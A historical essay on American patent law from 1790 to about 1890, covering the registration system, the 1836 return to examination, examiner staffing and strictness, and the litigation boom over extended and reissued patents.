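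A person who didn't want to wait to be sued could use the repeal procedure to challenge a patent. *Beauchamp on Founding-Era Patent Revocation* (Landau, 2019), a summary of research by the legal historian Christopher Beauchamp, reports that the first patent lawsuit in the United States was an attempt to revoke a patent on processing whale oil. Beauchamp compares these suits to the "popular actions" of the period, in which someone with no personal stake could go to court over a public wrong. Landau works for a technology industry association that wants patents to be easy to challenge today, so he has a reason to like this history, though he also reports that the records of the whale oil case don't show how it ended.

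Jones advised rival inventors to seek repeal of a competitor's patent because the arbitration Congress had provided for them seldom worked. Arbitrators could act only if both sides had paid the fee and filed complete papers, and they rarely did so before one of them received a patent.

Thornton suggested that Puglia seek repeal, promising him "a speedy process". But the trial in *Thompson v. Haight*, the repeal case about carpets, took several days because there were so many witnesses, and each side had two lawyers. Puglia could not afford even one. In September 1825 he wrote to Clay that he lived on what he earned each day by teaching, and that he did not have enough money even to publish notices against Sylvester around the country. Instead of suing, he formally gave up his patent and asked the government to pay him for the loss, comparing himself to a merchant who abandons a wrecked ship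 to the insurers.

After Thornton lost the dispute over copies, a shopkeeper could afford to find out what a patent covered and whether he had a good defence, though he might not be able to afford to defend himself in court. The office charged twenty cents for every hundred words and two dollars for a drawing. The specifications of 707 patents recorded by one clerk averaged about 950 words, so a full copy with its drawing cost about four dollars.

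### Whitney's gin and the winged gudgeon

One of the 22 patents of 1794 went to Eli Whitney for the cotton gin, a clearly useful machine that pulled the seeds out of cotton fibre. Whitney and his partner, Phineas Miller, meant to clean the planters' cotton themselves and keep a share of it. But a country mechanic could build a gin, and planters all over Georgia had their own made. Under the 1793 Act, the government also had to give a patent in 1796 to Hodgen Holmes, a Georgia mechanic, for a gin with saw teeth instead of Whitney's wires.

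Whitney and his partner lost their first suit in 1797, largely because the Act seemed to cover only people who both made and used a copy, not people who only used one. Congress corrected the wording in 1800. South Carolina agreed in 1801 to buy the rights for its planters for $50,000, and later suspended the payments. Whitney did not win a clear judgment on the merits in Georgia until his fourteen-year patent had almost expired, and the lawsuits consumed much of the money it brought in. In 1812 Congress declined to extend the patent.

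Van Ness named Whitney, Fulton and Oliver Evans as inventors whom litigation had reduced to "despair and poverty". That was too strong in Whitney's case, since he later ran a successful business making muskets. Registration is also hard to blame for most of his troubles. Even if the old board had examined and approved the gin, the planters would still have copied it, and their neighbours would still have sat on the Georgia juries. But examination might have denied Holmes a patent, or forced him to claim only his saw teeth.

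Millers commonly used the "winged gudgeon", an iron pin on which a wooden mill shaft turns. Its flat blades fit into the end of the shaft. Someone patented the idea of bevelling one edge. Thornton, who had been unable to prevent the patent, said publicly that the idea was not new and the patent was therefore invalid. The patentee sued him for libel.

A bevelled edge was a minor feature, so an individual miller would usually have found it cheaper to pay the patentee or stop using the part than to go to court. If a miller did fight and win, the others who had been asked to pay would benefit without spending anything, so each had a reason to leave the case to somebody else. Whitney's patent was worth so much that hundreds of people had an incentive to resist it, while a patent on something minor could survive because nobody challenged it.

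Evans's patent for flour-milling machinery belongs in neither group, although its lawsuits were among the best known of the period. The patent board examined and approved it in 1790, as the third patent it issued, so registration can't explain why Evans spent so long in court. According to Van Ness, a court declared the patent void and Congress then passed a special Act allowing Evans a new one. In *Evans v. Weiss*, the court held that Evans could stop people who had built his machinery while he had no valid patent. Van Ness thought the special Act unconstitutional, because the invention already belonged to the public and Congress could not take it back. The board's examination had approved an invention that was probably new, but it could not prevent a faulty patent or a dispute over what Congress could do once the patent failed.

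### Van Ness's warning

Van Ness discussed the whole patent system at length in a case about carpets, though he did not need to do so to decide it. He reported that the government had granted more than three thousand patents since 1790, including more than a hundred for ways of making nails, about eighty for steam engines and steamboats, sixty or seventy for washing machines and fifty for churns. He described a typical patentee as someone who took a tool that had always been straight, made it crooked, and "swore out a patent". The patentee then raised the price, and if buyers objected he showed them the great seal of the United States. Others, he said, travelled the country looking for new machines, added or removed a wheel, and patented the result.

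He wanted officials to examine whether an invention was new and useful before granting a patent, as the 1790 Act had required. He noted that England had a second protection against frivolous applications, because a patent there cost more than six hundred dollars. He did not much like this safeguard, but he thought it would deter all but "very sturdy impostors". The American fee was thirty dollars, so an impostor had little to lose.

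Van Ness's numbers are weaker evidence than he thought. A hundred nail patents may well include dozens of real improvements, since American manufacturers were competing to make nails by machine, and he did not go through them. As a judge, he also saw only the patents that people fought over in court. His point about the seal is stronger, because Craig, who dealt with applicants every day and had no lawsuit to decide, said much the same five years later, and senators repeated it in 1836.

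### How many lawsuits were there?

If registration simply moved the work of judging patents from officials to judges, the number of lawsuits should indicate how much work that was. The economic historian Zorina Khan collected all 795 patent decisions published by American courts from 1790 to 1860. Six date from 1800 to 1809, 37 from the 1810s, 36 from the 1820s and 37 from the 1830s.

Reported cases probably undercount the patent lawsuits of this period. They stayed level for thirty years while grants multiplied, so if they followed the real number of lawsuits, a patent of the 1830s was much less likely to end up in court than one of the 1810s. However, Craig reported at the start of 1834 that litigation had become so common that one of his clerks did almost nothing but copy drawings and papers for it. Craig was asking for more staff and may have exaggerated, but three or four cases a year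 could hardly have kept a clerk busy.

Beauchamp argued in *The First Patent Litigation Explosion* (2016) that published decisions are "nearly useless" for measuring how many disputes there were. Most lawsuits ended without a decision because the parties settled or gave up. Only some decisions were published, and these were not a fair sample, because publication depended on the habits of individual judges and of the reporters who collected their opinions. Those habits differed between courts and changed over time, so the same number of reported cases in the 1810s and the 1830s could reflect very different numbers of suits.

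Beauchamp also objects to Khan's measure of how readily Americans sued. Khan divided the cases reported in each decade by the patents granted in it. But a patent lasted fourteen years, and people often sued on one long after the grant, so many of the cases in any decade concerned patents from the one before. When grants were rising fast, as they were around 1830, this made the rate of litigation look too low, because most of the new patents had not yet had time to cause a dispute.

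He prefers to count the suits filed, using court records, and his figures begin in 1840. Nobody has made a similar count for the registration years. Van Ness thought in the 1820s that suits for damages had "not been numerous", though he expected many more. Even a complete list of filings would miss disputes that never reached a court, like Puglia's and the ones Craig described.

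## Why did Congress bring examination back in 1836?

Congress restored examination because registration had created a trade in worthless patents, and because the number of patents had outgrown the office that issued them. People had complained about worthless patents since at least 1809, but Congress passed a new law only after a senator who wanted a patent himself took up the subject in the last days of 1835.

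### Complaints that went nowhere

*Anti-Monopoly & Pro-Commerce* (Taylor 2024) collects the early complaints, many of them from Walterscheid's history. Thornton wrote in 1809 that many patents were useless "except to give work to the lawyers". In 1813 Thomas Cooper, who edited a journal of arts and sciences, told of a speculator who claimed to hold a patent on burning stone coal in a blacksmith's forge. The speculator said that any blacksmith would rather pay a couple of dollars than fight. At two dollars each, fifteen blacksmiths would have covered the thirty-dollar patent fee. A federal judge in Pennsylvania told a jury much the same story in 1835. Cooper had only heard about the case, and the judge may have heard it from him, so the two accounts may be a single anecdote.

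In 1816 President Madison asked Congress to put "further restraints" on the issue of patents to "wrongful claimants". A Senate committee dropped the matter within a month, and the House postponed a bill indefinitely. Residents of Pennsylvania petitioned Congress at about the same time, also without success.

In 1817 Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice, defined a useful invention so loosely that almost anything harmless qualified. At most, his definition made bad patents harder to defeat at trial. Thornton, Cooper and Madison were all complaining before 1817, and officials could not refuse to patent a useless invention, however the courts defined "useful". Taylor, a former counsel to a House Judiciary subcommittee who wants patents to be easier to challenge, nonetheless puts much of the blame on Story.

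### Ruggles, Ellsworth and Keller

Ruggles was a state supreme court judge before he entered the Senate in 1835. According to Walterscheid, he was interested in mechanics and hoped to become a patentee, which seems to be why he visited the Patent Office soon after he reached Washington. On 31 December he told the Senate about the problems he had heard of there and asked for a committee to look into them. The Senate made him the committee's chairman.

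According to USPTO's *Henry L. Ellsworth*, Ellsworth resigned as mayor of Hartford, Connecticut, in June 1835, two months after his election, to become superintendent of the Patent Office. His most experienced employee was Charles Keller, the machinist who had warned applicants informally under Pickett. Keller was self-taught, had worked under Thornton for six years, and had drafted his own proposals for reform.

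Historians disagree about who deserves the credit. Swanson notes that Robert Post credits Keller and Daniel Preston credits Ellsworth. She thinks Keller supplied the practical lessons, while Ellsworth and Ruggles had the influence to turn them into law. Her evidence for Keller's draft is a letter published in *Scientific American* in 1859, more than twenty years later, while Ellsworth's views survive in his own words. But Ellsworth had been in the job for less than seven months and had no technical training, so he probably relied on someone like Keller to tell him what an examiner could do.

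The committee asked the Secretary of State what needed to change, and he passed the question to Ellsworth. Ellsworth's reply of 29 January 1836, the *letter from Henry L. Ellsworth regarding defects in patent system*, contains much of what Ruggles told the Senate three months later.

Ellsworth called delay one of the greatest evils. A patent took two or three months on average, whereas Joseph Grant, the hatter, had waited eight days in 1825. Nobody was judging the invention, but each patent needed the signatures of three high officials, and nearly half of those issued since July had been sent more than two hundred miles for one signature. In that time the Attorney General, who checked the form of the patents, had found one that was imperfect, and its defect would not have made it void.

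The office was also disorganised. It had received more than six hundred applications since July, and before then nobody had filed incoming letters. When an honest inventor asked whether his machine would infringe an earlier patent, the staff had to search seven thousand patents, which could take days.

Ellsworth wanted the head of the office, or some other official, to be able to stop an application if the invention was old or conflicted with an earlier patent. He proposed hiring "scientific men" as examiners and buying them a good library. He had leafed through a German book and found a drawing of a device that someone had patented and was selling as new.

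As a weaker alternative, he suggested that if Congress would not let the office refuse patents, it could let the office write on a patent that the invention seemed to be old or to infringe another. This would have formalized Thornton's habit of writing "alleged". It might have worked fairly well, because swindlers relied on showing people the document. But an honest patentee would still have had to sue rivals who held marked patents. Ruggles's report did not mention the idea.

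### The four evils

Ruggles presented the committee's report and a bill on 28 April 1836, and the Senate ordered 3,000 extra copies. He blamed the 1793 Act for four evils.

A "considerable portion" of all patents, he wrote, were void because they overlapped with one another or covered things the public already had a right to use. He blamed this partly on dishonesty, but also on careless claims and on applicants who did not know what people had already invented at home or abroad. The void patents produced the second evil, a flood of monopolies that hindered honest patentees and anyone using ordinary machinery. The third was the lawsuits that followed.

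The fourth was fraud, and Ruggles described one scheme. Suppose that in 1835 a model of Pell's stove, with its sliding plate, stands in the Patent Office's model room. A visitor copies the plate, moves the handle to the other side, and applies for a patent in the next room. Nobody can refuse him. He then travels to places where no one has heard of Pell and sells the right to make the stove, one county or township at a time. The patent is void, so his customers have no valid right to the stove, and Pell can sue them if they make it.

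Ellsworth's letter shows that buying rights by the county was risky even when the seller was honest. The 1793 Act let a patentee sell the whole patent or a fraction of it, such as a half, but not the rights to a territory. One buyer had acquired a patent for the entire country except three counties, and a court threw out his suit because he did not legally own the patent.

Neither Ruggles nor Ellsworth counted cases of the model-room scheme. Ruggles wrote that people had told the committee it was "not uncommon". Ellsworth, who was probably one of those people, wrote that visitors copied models and then demanded similar patents. His one specific case was an applicant whom the office had warned, the week before, that his patent would infringe earlier ones. The man insisted and got the patent. His case shows that an applicant could knowingly take out a bad patent, but Ellsworth didn't say whether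 he had copied a model.

### Counts and estimates

Ruggles gave average numbers of patents granted for most of the period since 1790. Multiplying these by the thirty-dollar fee gives a rough estimate of what the office could earn.

| Period | Patents granted per year | Fees at $30 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1790–1800 | 26 | $780 |
| 1800–1810 | 91 | $2,730 |
| 1810–1820 | 200 | $6,000 |
| The ten years before the report | 535 | $16,050 |
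| 1835 | 776 | $23,280 |
| 1836, projected | 1,096 | $32,880 |

The first row overstates the income, because the early patents cost only four or five dollars. The last row is the committee's projection, which multiplies the 274 patents of the first quarter by four. Ruggles put the total up to 31 March 1836 at 9,731, more than twice as many as England or France had issued in the same years. The counts vary a little between sources; for example, Swanson gives 737 patents for 1835 instead of 776.

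The figure of about $152,000 in unspent fees is also fairly firm, since it was a balance in the Treasury's accounts. Ellsworth had put it at about $150,000 in January, in line with Craig's earlier figure.

The figure for fraud is much weaker. Ruggles wrote that people paid an estimated "several hundred thousand dollars" a year for void patents, many of them obtained by fraud, but he gave no calculation. He probably took the figure from Ellsworth, who had written that "it is believed" that people paid that much each year for improperly obtained patents. If the estimate is right, the public lost at least ten times what the government was collecting in patent fees. But Ellsworth could observe only applicants, not sales in distant counties, so even the order of magnitude is uncertain.

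Ruggles said of lawsuits only that they were increasing at an alarming rate. Ellsworth reported that more than a hundred were pending in the federal courts. His office supplied papers for patent suits, so he could have known the rough number, though he did not explain how he had counted.

### How the new Act answered the old faults

Ruggles's bill became law on 4 July 1836, sixty-seven days after he introduced it. Congress created a Patent Office within the State Department under a Commissioner, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. It also funded an examining clerk at $1,500 a year, which made examining somebody's main job. The board of 1790 had failed because its members lacked time. Ruggles pointed out that a Secretary of State who examined every application would have little time for anything else and was no better qualified for the work than any other official.

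Ruggles wanted the reviewers to have a standing "altogether above a mere clerkship". The bill, as the Mechanic's Magazine printed it, called the new official an "examiner of patents". Congress changed the title to "examining clerk" and set the salary $200 a year below the chief clerk's.

Examiners mainly checked whether an invention was new. Congress also restored the words "sufficiently useful and important" from the 1790 Act, but gave the official who applied them less discretion. The old board could refuse a petition, and the applicant could not appeal. The new Commissioner had to issue the patent if the invention was new and he considered it useful and important enough.

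Letting applicants narrow a claim, as Pell could, dealt with a fault of registration that hurt honest people. Many patentees described a whole machine when they had improved only part of it, and so risked losing everything in court. Ellsworth gave the example of a farmer who had to pay for the right to use a plough when only a bolt might be new. Under the 1836 Act, an applicant could correct this mistake before anyone paid for a licence or went to court, and the examiner knew from the exact claim what to compare with earlier inventions.

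The appeal board improved on the arbitration of 1793. The old arbitrators were unpaid, and two of the three were usually friends of the rival applicants, as Ellsworth complained. Under the new Act all three members had to be disinterested, and each could earn up to ten dollars a case. Swanson ties the appeal to a change in politics. Jefferson's generation had trusted gentlemen in high office to judge fairly, but by the 1830s Ruggles's party, the Jacksonian Democrats, distrusted an official elite.

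Congress also changed how the office was funded. The Treasury had credited the fees to an account for hiring clerks, but nobody could spend them without a special Act. Under Ellsworth, the office's expenses were less than a quarter of its income, yet he could not hire a copyist when lawsuits stalled for lack of papers. From 1836 the fees went into a "patent fund" that paid the office's salaries and expenses.

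With the twenty-dollar refund, an applicant who gave up after a refusal had paid ten dollars for an expert opinion. Inventors were used to getting that opinion free by writing to the office to ask whether anything like their invention existed. In new instructions, which the Mechanic's Magazine printed, Ellsworth told them that the office would no longer answer such letters and would examine only paid applications.

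Other provisions dealt with narrower problems.

| Fault before 1836 | What the Act did |
|---|---|
| Three high officials had to sign each patent | Only the Secretary of State and the Commissioner signed |
| Arbitration covered only pending applications with complete papers | The Commissioner also checked for conflicts with unexpired patents, and the losing side could appeal |
| Buyers of territorial rights could not sue | Patentees could sell rights for a specified area, and buyers who recorded them for $3 could sue |
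| Inventors patented untested ideas for fear of copyists | A $20 caveat entitled them to notice of any rival application for a year |
| Copies cost twenty cents per hundred words, and Thornton had withheld them | Anyone could buy a copy for ten cents per hundred words |
| The office had few technical books | Congress set aside $1,500 for a library |
| Foreigners living abroad could not get patents | They could, for $500 if British and $300 otherwise |

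Finally, Congress barred everyone who worked in the office from acquiring any interest in a patent, except by inheritance. Thornton, who had patented his own inventions and fought Fulton over steamboats, could not have kept his post under that rule. The version of the bill printed in the Mechanic's Magazine lacks this clause, so Congress probably added it later.

The ban did not cover senators. On 13 July 1836 Senator Ruggles, whose bill had created the post of examiner, received the first patent under the new Act, for a locomotive designed to climb inclined tracks. Ellsworth was Commissioner by then, and Keller became the only examiner, so Keller presumably judged Ruggles's application.

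### Which pressures mattered most

The trade in bad patents was the main reason Congress chose examination. A president, a judge, several superintendents and a Senate committee all described it over more than twenty-five years. Some of them had reasons to exaggerate, but their reasons differed. Ruggles called preventing these evils "the first and most desirable object" of the reform. But the abuse can't explain why Congress acted in 1836, since Congress had ignored the same complaint in 1816.

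The growth in the number of patents explains the timing better, and it is the best measured of the pressures. The government granted nearly four times as many patents in 1835 as in an average year of the 1810s, while the staff who processed them hardly grew. If the share of bad patents stayed the same, swindlers had nearly four times as many to use. Growth alone would have justified more clerks and fewer signatures, both of which Ellsworth requested. The case for letting officials refuse patents also depended on the fraud.

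Walterscheid thinks the reform had lacked a champion in Congress. Senator Ruggles's influence is hard to separate from the growth in the number of patents, because a busier office gave him more to complain about. Still, Jones and Craig had described the same abuses only a few years earlier, and neither had a senator to write a bill. Ruggles's bill passed quickly, which suggests that few people in Congress had been defending registration.

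Lawsuits were a less important reason for bringing examination back. The hundred pending suits were far more than the three or four reported decisions a year would suggest, but few compared with the seven thousand patents that Ellsworth's staff had to search, and no earlier count exists to show whether suits were rising. Van Ness, in the Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York, had warned of future litigation a decade before, and both Ellsworth and Ruggles were still warning of it in 1836. The demand on reviewers' time, the main reason for ending examination in 1793, was no longer a reason for or against it. It did affect the design of the new system, because everyone now understood that cabinet officers could not do the work.

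### Could Congress have done this in 1793?

Ruggles thought the country had changed since Congress set up registration. Americans then lived by farming and trade, he wrote, and "our workshops were in Europe". The War of 1812 forced them to manufacture for themselves, and patents multiplied from an average of 73 a year before the war.

In the 1790s, the patent office's fees would not have covered an examiner's salary. The office took in $660 in 1793, less than half of what one examiner earned in 1836. The whole staff that Congress authorised in 1836 cost about $11,550 a year, equal to the fees on 385 patents, and the government did not grant that many in a year until the 1820s or later. But by 1814 the office was taking in $6,090 and spending about $2,550, which left enough for two examiners at the 1836 salary, so Congress could have afforded an examiner more than twenty years before it hired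 one.

Even in 1793, Congress had the cheaper option of paying outside experts to examine applications. The 1836 Act paid such experts up to ten dollars to sit on an appeal. At that rate, hiring one expert for each of the few dozen applications a year would have cost a few hundred dollars, which a thirty-dollar fee could have covered. Rumsey had already proposed a board of experts by then.

Manufacturing probably helped more by making it possible to check whether an invention was new. An examiner in 1793 could have compared an application only with 57 American patents and his own knowledge. By 1836 the office had nearly ten thousand specifications, though they were badly indexed, and several thousand models, about five hundred of them in a dark garret. It also had Keller, who had spent years reading the specifications. The office had built this collection under registration, which required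 every applicant to file a description and, often, a model.

The surplus also made it easier to win support for the reform. Ruggles devoted several paragraphs of his report to a fireproof building where visitors could admire American inventions alongside fine fabrics, polished marble and "Indian curiosities". On the day Congress passed the new patent law, it also voted $108,000 for the building, all from fees that inventors had already paid.

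## Did examination after 1836 solve the problems it was meant to solve?

Examination solved some of these problems. Examiners refused between a third and a half of the early applications and made most successful applicants narrow their claims. But Congress hired examiners too slowly, the examiners disagreed about how strict to be, and lawsuits, which Ruggles had expected to dwindle, reached hundreds a year.

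### The first year and the fire

At first Charles Keller was the only examiner. The office received about 400 applications between July and December 1836. Commissioner Ellsworth reported in a letter in the U.S. Senate's *Document 58, 24th Congress, 2d Session* (1837) that he had granted 95 patents, rejected some of the other applications, and sent others back for correction, while a hundred were still waiting. Nobody had yet used the new appeal board.

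Some applications took a lot of work to examine. One, for a rotary engine, conflicted with three caveats, which were notices that inventors could file for unfinished inventions, and each caveat overlapped with American and European patents. The examiner had to go through many volumes, some in foreign languages, to work out what each inventor could claim. Swanson notes that Ellsworth was suggesting a second examiner within four months. He wrote that with only one, a single illness would stop the office's work.

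The Patent Office burned on 15 December 1836, while builders were still working on the fireproof building that Congress had funded in July. The fire destroyed about 7,000 models, 9,000 drawings, 168 volumes of records, the new library and the hundred cases on the examiner's desk.

An examiner can tell whether an invention is new only by comparing it with earlier ones, and most of the evidence of earlier American inventions was now gone. Ruggles warned that without the models and drawings, many of the old conflicts between patents would return. He thought the office could recover six or seven thousand of about ten thousand patents by copying the owners' originals. He also thought it should replace 3,000 of the models, at a cost of about $100,000. Congress passed a supplementary act in March 1837, and by November the office had a second examiner.

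The government granted 435 patents in 1837, 41 per cent below Swanson's figure for 1835 (737) and 44 per cent below Ruggles's (776). Examination was one cause of the drop, but a financial panic that began in 1837 and disruption from the fire also contributed. Beauchamp notes that grants did not return to their earlier level until 1849.

The allowance rate, the share of applications that end in a patent, is a better measure of what the examiners did. Under registration it had been nearly 100 per cent. Ellsworth estimated that it fell to about 66 per cent. The examiner who edited the *Journal of the Franklin Institute* put it at "probably about one half" in *The Patent Office* (1837), published there, and said he had not troubled to work out the exact number. Neither man published a count, so the true rate could lie anywhere in that range.

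Ellsworth expected to alter three-quarters of the patents he granted, because the applicants had claimed more than they had invented. The examiner said that fewer than a third of applications passed as filed. Examination therefore most often led to a narrower claim, which helped people like Ellsworth's farmer with the plough.

The examiners did not try to judge whether an invention was worth having. The examiner wrote that the office could refuse an altogether trifling invention, but not one he merely thought worthless. The office also gave applicants the benefit of the doubt, on the ground that a court and jury could settle the matter later.

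### Too few examiners

Patent applications dipped to 761 in 1842 and then rose steadily. Commissioner Joseph Holt's annual report, which Scientific American published as *Commissioner of Patents* (1858), lists the figures from 1841 on.

| Year | Applications | Patents granted | Grants per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 847 | 495 | 58 |
| 1844 | 1,045 | 502 | 48 |
| 1847 | 1,531 | 572 | 37 |
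| 1850 | 2,193 | 995 | 45 |
| 1853 | 2,673 | 958 | 36 |
| 1854 | 3,324 | 1,902 | 57 |
| 1855 | 4,435 | 2,024 | 46 |
| 1856 | 4,960 | 2,502 | 50 |
| 1857 | 4,771 | 2,910 | 61 |

The last column is only a rough guide to the allowance rate. The office often decided applications in a later year than it received them, and Holt's grant figures include designs and corrected patents.

Congress added examiners slowly. Charles Page, who had spent ten years in the office as an examiner, complained in the American Polytechnic Journal's *The Patent Office* (1853) that there were only six examinerships. The House had passed a bill for a seventh, but the Senate let it fail. Six examiners would have had to decide about 445 applications each that year, with help from assistants. Page added that the pay was too low to keep examiners, who resigned to sell what they knew once they had learned the job. He had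 done the same and now represented inventors before the office.

Applicants in the early 1850s waited six to twelve months before anyone looked at their cases, according to Scientific American (1857). In 1836 Ellsworth had called a wait of two or three months one of the greatest evils of the registration system. An inventor could backdate a patent by no more than six months, so anyone who waited longer had no protection for the first part of the wait.

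Charles Mason, who became Commissioner in 1853, doubled the number of examiners. In 1854 the office granted twice as many patents as the year before, although applications rose by only a quarter. Much of that jump probably came from clearing the backlog of undecided applications. *Scientific American* wrote that under Mason the delays had "wholly disappeared". Three weeks later it reported that the examiners were still catching up on old work, and that inventors of farm machinery had waited a long time because their chief examiner had been ill. Even with more staff, each field evidently still depended on one person, the weakness that Ellsworth had noticed in 1836.

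Rejections were also expensive. In 1857 the office refunded $38,020 to applicants who withdrew after a refusal, or about 1,900 applications at twenty dollars each. It spent $15,450 more than it took in that year. Holt blamed the deficit on bills left over from 1856 and on a financial crisis that cut receipts in the autumn, but he also asked Congress to end the refunds. He argued that the fee paid for examining an application, which the office did whether or not it granted the patent.

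The number of patents continued to rise. Beauchamp reports more than 4,000 grants on more than 6,000 applications in 1859, and almost 13,000 grants in 1869. In 1870 Congress authorised nearly seventy examining posts and created first and second assistant examiners below the principal examiners. Page had proposed two grades of assistants years earlier, because he thought decisions would become less consistent as more people had the power to make them.

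### The fight over who should examine

Ruggles thought in 1837 that an examiner needed to know the principles of ten thousand American patents and thirty thousand European ones, as well as English and American patent law. The first commissioners looked for people who knew nearly this much. Candidates collected letters of recommendation from famous scientists, and most of the examiners had far more schooling than the inventors they judged. An examiner could refuse a mechanic's application because of a book in a language the mechanic couldn't read.

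The strongest attacks came from Munn & Co., the country's largest patent agency and the publisher of *Scientific American*. Swanson, drawing on the historian Robert Post, explains that the firm did not want to abolish examination, but argued that the "scientific men" were too strict and refused patents for things that any practical mechanic would have thought new. Munn & Co. had an interest in easier approval, since its business was getting patents for clients. But it also dealt with every examiner in the office and was one of the few outsiders who could compare them.

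Examiners differed greatly in how strictly they judged applications. By 1857, according to *Scientific American*, inventors expected any application for a railway improvement to be rejected, and a patent firm had for a year advised clients not to file inventions that would go to the examiner responsible for that field. Page had described the same problem in 1853. The Commissioner had no time to review difficult cases, so each examiner was in effect the judge for one field, and examiners had always applied some legal principles more strictly to some kinds of invention than to others.

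A low allowance rate in one field does not prove that its examiner was unfair. Railways were fashionable, and inventors may have repeatedly submitted the same few ideas. A better test is whether two examiners decided the same case differently, and sometimes they did. An examiner twice rejected D. D. Badger's application for an improved iron beam. Badger appealed, and Holt referred the case to two chief examiners, who disagreed. Holt then heard it himself and decided for Badger.

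Henry Renwick, an examiner who had trained as an engineer at Columbia College, defended the scientific men in 1850. He wrote that he and his colleagues helped inventors to claim everything they were entitled to, but that the office also had a duty to the public, and people were mistaken to think it existed to give a patent to anyone who found it convenient to apply. He pointed out that strict examination protected patentees too, because it stopped the office from granting somebody else a patent for the same invention.

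Congress moved the Patent Office to the new Department of the Interior in 1849. Robert McClelland, who ran the department from 1853, wanted the examiners' jobs for his party's supporters. Mason preferred to hire scientific men and resigned twice over McClelland's interference. Swanson writes that Holt, who succeeded Mason in 1857, dismissed most of the examiners and replaced them with men who had less scientific training. If so, most of the dismissals came after his first few months. *Scientific American* reported the removal of two chief examiners in October 1857, but in January 1858 it was still asking why he had not dismissed the older ones.

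Holt told the examiners to interpret the law generously, and he set up a permanent board of three chief examiners to hear appeals. By 1859 the office was granting roughly two patents for every three applications, up from little more than one in three in 1853. The political appointments explain only part of this rise, because grants per hundred applications had already reached 61 in 1857, and Holt took office only in September of that year. Mason also believed in giving inventors the benefit of the doubt. The autumn crisis raised the 1857 ratio too, because new filings fell while many of that year's grants were for earlier applications.

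The higher allowance rate in 1859 could mean that examiners had refused good inventions in 1853 or that they were approving bad ones by 1859. Court decisions offer some evidence that the office had become too generous. After the Civil War, judges began to require that an invention be more than a trivial technical step, and Swanson thinks this obliged the examiners to be "a little less kind".

From 1868 commissioners gave candidates competitive examinations in technical subjects, among the first in the federal civil service. Commissioner Samuel Fisher reported in 1870 that both self-taught and formally educated people did well in them. Swanson thinks the tests and the growth of the staff both helped to quiet the argument. When there were a handful of examiners, Munn & Co. could follow each one's decisions and name him in print. Once there were nearly seventy, this was much harder for outsiders.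 The complaints may have died down partly because differences between examiners were harder to see.

### The lawsuits did not go away

In January 1837 Ruggles predicted that if the examiners were good enough, court calendars would "cease to be crowded" with disputes between patentees. Beauchamp's count of lawsuits shows how wrong this prediction was. He went through the surviving files of the federal courts in New York City and Philadelphia for every tenth year from 1840 to 1910 and found a little over two thousand patent cases. He then compared the number of suits with the number of patents in force nationwide.

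| Year | Courts counted | Patent suits filed | U.S. patents in force | Suits per 1,000 patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | New York and Philadelphia | About 42 | 7,074 | 5.9 |
| 1850 | New York and Philadelphia | 227 | 7,571 | 30.0 |
| 1860 | New York and Philadelphia | About 200 | 22,294 | 9.0 |
| 1870 | New York and Philadelphia | About 340 | 84,828 | 4.0 |
| 1880 | New York and Philadelphia | 469 | 186,235 | 2.5 |
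| 2013 | All federal courts | 6,092 | 2,239,231 | 2.7 |

In 1850, courts in two cities had more than ten times as many suits per patent as the entire country had in 2013. The national rate for 1850 must have been even higher, since Beauchamp left out every other court. But he warns against reading too much into the comparison, because a patent suit cost much less in the nineteenth century.

One family's lawsuits also account for much of the 1850 figure. Zebulon Parker, a millwright from Ohio, had patented an improved water wheel in 1829. His agents travelled the countryside asking mill owners for between ten and fifty dollars each, and by 1849 more than two hundred of his cases were pending in Ohio. The next year his relative Oliver Parker, who owned the rights in five states, filed 150 suits in Philadelphia. Without those, the two cities had 77 suits, or about 10 per thousand patents, still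 nearly four times the national rate in 2013.

Parker's patent was granted under the registration system, so no examiner had judged whether the wheel was new. It was due to expire in 1843, but a board of three senior officials, one of them the Commissioner, extended it by seven years. The 1836 Act allowed this when an inventor had failed, through no fault of his own, to earn a reasonable reward. William Woodworth's patent on a machine for planing boards, granted in 1828, lasted until 1856 because the board extended it once and Congress extended it again. The syndicate that owned it fixed the price of planed boards, collected a royalty on each one, and told Congress in 1850 that it had spent $150,000 on litigation.

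More than two-thirds of the suits in Beauchamp's 1850 sample involved an extended patent. The patent in the median suit was over twenty years old, although the normal term was fourteen. Much of the litigation boom therefore came from patents granted under registration, which officials extended after examination had begun.

Examined patents produced many lawsuits too. Charles Goodyear patented his process for hardening rubber in 1844 and brought more than two hundred suits over the next decade. His original patent claimed a mixture of rubber, sulphur and white lead, treated with heat. By 1848 manufacturers could leave out the white lead, so in 1849 he obtained a corrected patent, called a reissue, that claimed the use of heat much more broadly. About half the suits in the 1860, 1870 and 1880 samples involved at least one reissued patent.

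Mason moved into this business after he left the Patent Office and became a patent lawyer. In 1863 he wrote in his diary that he and his partners would receive half of a patent on a reaping machine in return for getting it reissued. The machine was ingenious, he wrote, but the patent "was not what it ought to have been".

### Could better examination have prevented them?

Suppose the office grants Amos Pell a patent on his sliding plate in 1837. The plate is new, so the examiner is right to approve it. In 1851, when the patent's fourteen years run out, Pell persuades the Commissioner that he never earned a fair return and gets seven more years. He also obtains a reissue that claims any movable part for slowing the fire in a stove. By now dozens of foundries make stoves with such parts, and Pell sends agents to ask for ten dollars from every shopkeeper who sells one. The examiner could not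 have prevented the extension, the reissue or the requests for money when he approved the patent in 1837.

Stricter officials could have refused the extension. Between 1844 and 1848, fewer than a fifth of applicants succeeded. After Congress gave the decision to the Commissioner alone in 1848, the share rose above half, and from 1857 to 1877 it was about four-fifths. Stricter examiners could also have refused the reissue, since the Patent Office had to approve the new claim. The generosity that *Scientific American* praised in the 1850s therefore harmed millers, dentists and manufacturers who were not clients of any patent agency.

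Congress and the courts eventually reduced both practices. In 1861 Congress abolished administrative extensions for new patents. In 1882 the Supreme Court held that waiting too long to seek a broader reissue could void a patent. Reissue applications fell from over six hundred a year in the late 1870s to fewer than a hundred by 1887, and in the 1890 sample only 5 per cent of suits involved a reissued patent. Beauchamp thinks these changes helped end the boom. He also points to the rise of large companies, which were better able than small traders to settle disputes out of court.

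The mass suits against users are harder to blame on the Patent Office. A patentee could sue in a federal court hundreds of miles from the defendant's home, and a farmer would often pay ten dollars rather than travel there to defend himself. Some patentees hired local agents on commission, which gave the agents a strong reason to sue. As under registration, paying was often cheaper than fighting. Examination had removed some of the worst patents from the trade, but it made threats from the holders of approved patents more believable.

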